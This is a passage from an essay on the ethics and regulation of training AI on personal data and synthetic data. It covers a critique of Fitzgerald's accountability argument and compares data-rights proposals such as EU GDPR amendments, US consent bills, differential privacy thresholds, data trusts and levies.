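Andrew Fitzgerald, who studies media, argues in *Why Synthetic Data Can Never Be Ethical* (2024) that synthetic data can't meet a standard he takes from journalism, where acting ethically means being accountable. Under that standard, a person must be able to justify what she did, in public, to everyone it affects, and strangers must be able to demand reasons. Fitzgerald argues that once synthetic data has gone into a model, nobody can trace what effect it had, which makes systems that were already hard to explain even harder to explain. He thinks the trust that companies then ask of the public amounts to faith. He also fears that models will move from commercial uses into policing and war, where the public can't ask questions at all.

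His conclusion is too strong for his argument. Nobody can trace the effect of most individual real records in a large model either, so the same reasoning would condemn nearly all machine learning. He himself says that synthetic data worsens an existing lack of accountability, so the difference is one of degree. Some synthetic data is also easier to explain than real data. For example, experts who write rules for generating artificial patients can publish and defend each rule.

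Part of his evidence is weak too. He cites a study that, by his description, found that more than half of the AI health tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had no clinical validation on real patient data. That figure includes tools tested on data collected earlier for other purposes, which can be real patient data. He also says that the makers of the tools with no validation data probably used synthetic data, but a missing test doesn't show what data a tool was trained on.

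He is more convincing about accountability. Rules that protect real participants also require researchers to justify their work to someone else, and that requirement disappears when a hospital waives ethics review because its records are synthetic. Barocas and Nissenbaum make a similar point about consent. In medicine, an ethics board must decide that a study's benefits justify its risks before any patient is asked to consent, so consent was never meant to be the only safeguard. They argue that for much other data, consent or anonymity has been enough to permit almost anything.

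Susser and Seeman (2024) take a milder view in *Critical Provocations for Synthetic Data*, published in the same journal issue. They allow that some of the enthusiasm may be warranted but object to treating synthetic data as a solution without drawbacks to every problem of access. Regulators have been friendlier still. According to Martin and Newell (2024), in *Synthetic Data, Synthetic Media, and Surveillance*, the G7 data protection authorities published an example in March 2024 meant to show the value of synthetic data for privacy. A hospital could meet most of Fitzgerald's standard by publishing how it made its synthetic records, who may buy them and why, and by answering questions from patients and from the people on whom buyers use the results.

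### Which reasons outlast the information

The table shows who can appeal to each reason for each derivative.

| Reason | Depends on | Near-copy of her chart | Differentially private records | Prediction about a stranger | Clone of her voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Retention | The woman | Almost nobody | The stranger | The woman |
| Protection from harm | Effect | The woman, if someone could recognise her | Anyone a buyer uses them against | The stranger | The woman, and anyone the clone deceives |
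| Limits of her consent | Contribution | The woman, if the training went beyond them | The woman, on the same condition | Not the stranger | The woman |
| Norms of the setting | Retention or effect | The woman | Patients generally, depending on the buyer | The stranger, depending on who sees it | The woman |
| Fair return | Contribution | All 10,000 patients | All 10,000 patients | Not the stranger | The woman |
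| Unwanted projects | Contribution | Patients who reject the project | Patients who reject the project | Not the stranger | The woman |
| Shared interests | Effect | Patients with the same disease | Everyone whom buyers could judge by them | Everyone whom the tool could judge | Few people besides her |

Once a derivative no longer retains information about its contributors, concerns about control and exposure no longer apply to them. Most rights of access, correction and erasure rest on these two concerns, so it makes sense for those rights to lapse at the same point. People who think that duties end with identifiability are right to this extent.

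They are wrong to treat the remaining reasons as if they were also about exposure. If the hospital went beyond what the woman had agreed to, removing every trace of her from the generator doesn't undo that. The hospital still owes her an explanation and perhaps a remedy, and it owes the patients as a group some answer about the money. Buyers who knew what the hospital had done share these obligations, but the obligations don't give her a right to inspect or delete every downstream model.

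Moral reasons based on harm and shared interests still apply however the data changes form, because they never depended on where the data came from. Only the people judged with the tool can appeal to these reasons, and whoever uses the tool owes them an answer. The stranger at the clinic has as strong a claim as the woman does when her own doctor uses the tool on her.

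## How well do the proposed data rights for AI work?

The stranger at the clinic needs rules about how people use the tool, while the woman with the rare disease may want rules about how the hospital trains it. Most proposals for data rights in AI help only one of them. The table compares the main proposals by which link between a person and a derivative triggers protection, whom they leave out, whether anyone can check compliance, and what they cost.

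| Proposal | Link that triggers it | Whom it leaves out | Can anyone check? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to object before training | Contribution | People who hear about the training too late | Partly, from the developer's records | Data from people who object |
| Commitments to regulators | Contribution | People whose data other developers use | Mostly only the regulator | Regulators' time |
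| Consent before training | Contribution | People the model judges | Through lawsuits or a regulator | Data from everyone who doesn't reply |
| Conditions in research contracts | Contribution | People the model judges | Not once a copy has left | Fewer scientists can test or reuse a model |
| Differential privacy threshold | Retention | Groups, and people the model judges | Yes, with access to the code | Accuracy on rare cases |
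| Provenance records | None on their own | Anyone without a right to enforce | Yes, if someone audits them | Record-keeping |
| Data trusts and cooperatives | Contribution | Non-members | Members can question the trustees | Staff and members' time |
| Levies | Contribution, as a group | People who want control, not money | Yes, from company accounts | Money |

### Objecting before training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included a new GDPR article on AI. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that the article would recognise developing and running AI as a potential legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if it needs the data and people's interests don't outweigh its own. The Commission's version would also have given people an unconditional right to object.

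The clause was nearly dropped. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities called it unnecessary, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The member states rejected it in an April draft, which Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported as final. Denmark then complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was hard to see any real simplification left for AI. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, revived the clause as Article 88bis, and on 21 October the member states included it in their negotiating position.

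*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a narrower exception for sensitive data such as health records. It covers small amounts left over in a larger dataset, but developers may not collect such data deliberately for training. They must delete any they find or, if they can't, stop it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

The hospital couldn't use this exception because it would be training on health records on purpose, so it would still need explicit consent or a law that permits the use. Another part of the Council's position might help it more. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the member states also want a new definition of scientific research and exemptions for researchers from some duties.

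As Cornelißen describes it, a new Article 25a would also add a rule to the GDPR that coded data isn't personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone, much as the CJEU held in *EDPS v SRB*. If the hospital sent coded charts to an independent company that couldn't identify the woman, she would have no right to object to the company training AI on them. She would have to object to the hospital before it sent the charts.

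### Does the clause favour AI companies?

Max Schrems, who founded the privacy group noyb, calls the clause "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The group reads the clause as making it automatically lawful for companies to use almost any personal data without asking, including decades-old posts and data about people who were never their customers. Cornelißen thinks companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's, because the legal basis the clause refers to requires it.

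The clause's effect depends on how this disagreement is resolved. If companies still have to pass the test, the clause mostly confirms what many already do. Under the EDPB's guidelines on legitimate interest (2026), which became final in November, organisations must do the balancing case by case and document it in advance. They also cannot use this legal basis if a less intrusive method would work just as well. A developer that could get equally good results from properly anonymous synthetic data therefore could not rely on legitimate interest to use real records. If the clause instead presumes that companies pass the test, it removes most of this protection.

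noyb has a stronger point about the safeguards. The member states added references to the existing right to object and to existing duties, which the group says would apply anyway. Their version also looks weaker than the Commission's, because an organisation can refuse an ordinary objection if it has compelling grounds.

Supporters mainly want legal certainty. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, argues that unclear law has held back European developers. Meta's experience supports this. Barczentewicz's *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* reports that the Irish regulator seemed not to object to Meta's plan to train on public posts, starting on 27 May 2025, while Hamburg's authority opened its own inquiry. A court in Cologne then refused a consumer group's request to stop the training. A single rule would spare companies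 this uncertainty, but it needn't apply only to AI. According to the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia told the other member states that a special rule for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

Whichever reading is correct, the right to object is weak in practice. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls it "largely theoretical" once the data is in a trained model, and the failures of unlearning mostly support this. People therefore need to hear about the training beforehand. Meta could notify its users, but under the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping, a company that scrapes the web may not have to tell each person if that would take disproportionate effort. The right works best for customers whose email addresses the company already has.

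Some of the people who would apply the new rule dislike it. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent (Kitson, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, 2026). The sample is small and comes from one industry. Teachers' unions also urged governments to reject the clause because it would cover students' and teachers' data (ETUCE, *Students are not for Data Mining*, 2026).

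Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's objections included the protection of trade secrets and the rules on cookies, so its vote wasn't a vote for stronger privacy. According to noyb's *KI* (2026), the German government had earlier asked for tighter limits on people's rights to information, correction and erasure when dealing with AI companies.

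None of the proposals is law yet. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament agrees on its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The campaign site behind GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments. A June draft from the two responsible committees largely kept people's existing rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

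### Bargaining with developers

Regulators can get results without new laws. In October 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said that ten AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) lists clearer information for the public, better ways to exercise data rights and tougher checks on safeguards among the changes made or promised. The ICO had chosen 11 developers, partly by their UK market share. It paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

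This approach is quick and reaches the companies that affect the most people, but a hospital with a small synthetic data generator would probably never be on the list. Outsiders also depend on the ICO to find out whether companies keep their promises. The ICO says current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with the law, and it has raised the problem with the government.

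Several companies planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read after a user connected an email or messaging account. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that the companies had agreed not to do this (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). The regulator called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and a breach of the GDPR.

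It stressed that people who write to a user are unlikely to know that an agent is reading their messages. Suppose the woman emails her sister about her diagnosis, and the sister connects an agent to her own inbox. The sister can agree to the use of what she wrote, but she can't agree for the woman. An opt-out doesn't help the woman either, because she may have no account with the company and may not know to object.

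The regulator's statement made no exception for training that users agree to. It is not a court ruling, and it doesn't name the companies, so customers can't tell which companies made the promise. The same reasoning applies to family history in medical charts, although a hospital usually has a medical reason to record it.

### Asking permission first

Two American bills would reverse the default by requiring companies to get people's consent before training on their data. One of them, the AI CONSENT Act, was introduced by Senators Peter Welch and Ben Ray Luján in March 2024. It would have required online platforms to get express informed consent before training AI on a consumer's personal data, and the FTC would have enforced it. The bill didn't settle how to treat de-identified data, but it would have had the FTC study whether de-identification still works now that AI can help reverse it.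 It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act in July 2025. Their bill would let people sue anyone who used their personal data or copyrighted work without express prior consent, including to train generative AI. It also covers AI output that imitates a person's data or is substantially derived from it. A successful plaintiff would get the largest of their actual losses, three times the defendant's profits from the use, and $1,000. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

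This second bill comes closest to treating contribution as enough for a legal claim. If the bill applied and the hospital trained its generator on 10,000 charts without consent, the hospital could owe at least $10 million, even if the synthetic records revealed nothing about anyone. The rule on output is harder to apply. A near-copy of the woman's chart is clearly derived from it, but an ordinary synthetic row is derived from all the charts together, without drawing substantially on any one of them.

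People could sue without a regulator's help, but they would first have to find out that a company had used their data. The minimum award would also make ordinary mistakes expensive. If a company trained on 1 million people's posts and a contractor lost their consent forms, the company could owe $1 billion without having harmed any of them.

Requiring consent also excludes people who don't answer. Suppose the hospital writes to all 10,000 patients and 4,000 reply, of whom 90% agree. It can use 3,600 charts if it needs consent, but 9,600 if patients only have a right to object. If patients decide independently at those rates, the chance of keeping all three charts for the woman's disease is about 5% with a consent requirement and 88% with a right to object.

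The 6,000 people who didn't reply haven't expressed a view, so neither requiring consent nor offering a right to object respects their choices better. A reasonable way to decide is to ask how much each use of their data would surprise them. Few patients would be shocked that a hospital studies its own records, but many would be shocked that it sells synthetic versions to insurers. That supports a right to object to the hospital's own research and a consent requirement for unrestricted sale.

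### Conditions that travel with the data

Researchers who want individual-level genomic data from the NIH usually have to apply and sign an agreement. In March 2025 the NIH extended its restrictions on this data to generative models trained on it, because it was worried that the models could leak the data. The notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, bars researchers from sharing such a model with people outside the approved group or keeping it after the project closes.

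The rule covers any model trained on the data, even if nobody has shown that the model leaks. The rule is easy to understand, but it stops scientists from sharing models that reveal nothing. UK LLC's ban on letting any model out of its secure system has the same drawback. UK Biobank's rule is more precise because it restricts only models that can produce participant-level records, but someone has to test each model.

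A British project called GRAIMATTER recommended in 2022 that secure research environments check models before releasing them, including with simulated attacks. Some checks are simple. A nearest-neighbour classifier diagnoses a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so the model consists of its training records, and releasing it releases them too. Neural networks are harder to check, and the membership inference results show that a test can easily miss one exposed patient.

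These agreements bind the researchers and their institutions, but participants usually can't enforce them. The NIH can't see whether a model that was supposed to be deleted is still on someone's laptop. It can withdraw access to future data, which matters a lot to a university but very little to someone who only wanted one model.

### A privacy threshold for release

Lawmakers could let organisations release a model or synthetic dataset freely if its training met a set level of differential privacy. The same guarantee would cover anything buyers made using only that release.

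Choosing a threshold for epsilon, the measure of privacy loss in differential privacy, is difficult. The US Census Bureau set a total epsilon of 19.61 for the population figures that states used to redraw voting districts after the 2020 census. At that level, one person's data could change the probability of a result by roughly a factor of e^19.61, or 330 million, so the formal limit rules out almost nothing in the worst case. The Bureau accepted this because more noise would have made the figures for small areas less useful. A threshold set high enough for everyone to meet may therefore protect people very little.

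A strict threshold can also make a model perform worse. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained with an epsilon of at most 2, and said it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so someone mentioned in many sequences gets much less protection. A legal threshold would have to specify the protected unit as well as the epsilon, and for a hospital that unit should be each patient's whole history.

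Auditors can disprove a developer's claim more easily than they can prove it. Suppose the hospital claims an epsilon of 1. An auditor trains many generators, half with a test record and half without, and guesses which ones included it. If she is right nine times in ten when she guesses that it was included, the odds are 9 to 1, so epsilon must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2. The claim is then false, barring a small chance that she was lucky. If her guesses are no better than chance, a better attack might still succeed, so she also has to read the code.

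### Records of where data came from

None of these rules works well if nobody knows what data a model was trained on. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Large providers using the Commission's template are expected to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to disclose whether their training data includes personal information and whether they used synthetic data.

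These summaries help journalists and regulators, but the woman couldn't use one to find out whether a model was trained on her chart. Their accuracy also depends on the records behind them. Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined more than 1,800 text datasets in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), and found that popular hosting sites left out the licence more than 70% of the time and often gave the wrong one when they included it. Developers who copied those labels would have passed on the mistakes.

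Detailed records can create a privacy problem, since a list of every chart used to train a haemophilia model is a list of people with haemophilia. The hospital could keep that list itself and give each batch of synthetic records a number that buyers must pass on. If it later found that a batch exposed someone, it could publish the batch's number without naming anyone. Numbering batches would take almost no effort at the time of sale, but without the numbers it may be impossible to work out years later where the records went.

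### Trusts, cooperatives and unions

Few people have time to read every request for their data. In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed that people pool their data rights in a trust, whose trustees would have a legal duty to act in the members' interests. People could choose between trusts with different aims, such as favouring medical research or refusing all commercial use. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, works on a similar principle. Its members hold their health data in personal accounts and decide which projects may use it.

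A trust can negotiate over the group's contribution, where individual rights are weakest. Like CARE, it has a problem when leaders decide for members, although a member can leave a trust more easily than a community. The stranger at the clinic gets no protection unless the trustees also consider people outside the trust.

Trustees need bargaining power, too. American actors won rules on digital replicas in 2023, including consent and payment, after a strike that stopped film and television production. Patients can't refuse treatment to pressure a hospital, and a trust representing 300 of the hospital's 10,000 patients could withhold little data. A patients' association for a rare disease has more bargaining power, because a company that wants to model the disease may have no other source of data. The association's strongest threat is to withhold that data, but then its own members would lose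 the diagnostic tool.

### Paying contributors

Paying people for their data requires a way to divide the money, and a leave-one-out comparison does this badly. Suppose the synthetic records are worth €300,000 more if they represent the woman's disease, and any one of the three patients' charts is enough for that. Removing one chart changes nothing, so each patient appears to have contributed nothing. If all three charts are necessary, removing any one loses the whole €300,000, so the patients' contributions appear to add up to €900,000.

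Economists often use the Shapley value instead, which averages how much each person adds over every order in which people could join. If one chart is enough, the first patient to join adds the full €300,000. Each of the three patients is first in a third of the orders, so each gets €100,000. If all three charts are necessary, the last to join adds the full amount, and each again gets €100,000. The split is fair, but calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation because every possible group of patients would need its own training run, and twenty patients form more than a million groups. Researchers can approximate the figures, but contributors would find it hard to check them.

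A levy avoids the calculation by charging companies a share of revenue and spending the money on the group. If the hospital sold its records for €2 million, a 5% levy would raise €100,000, or €10 for each of the 10,000 patients. Sending those payments might use up much of the money, so a grant for patient services or rare-disease research would do more good. The nearly empty Cali Fund suggests that companies won't pay unless the law makes them.

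Levies work best where the hospital has properly asked for consent and protected everyone's privacy, because a person who objects to helping an insurer won't change her mind if the insurer funds a clinic.
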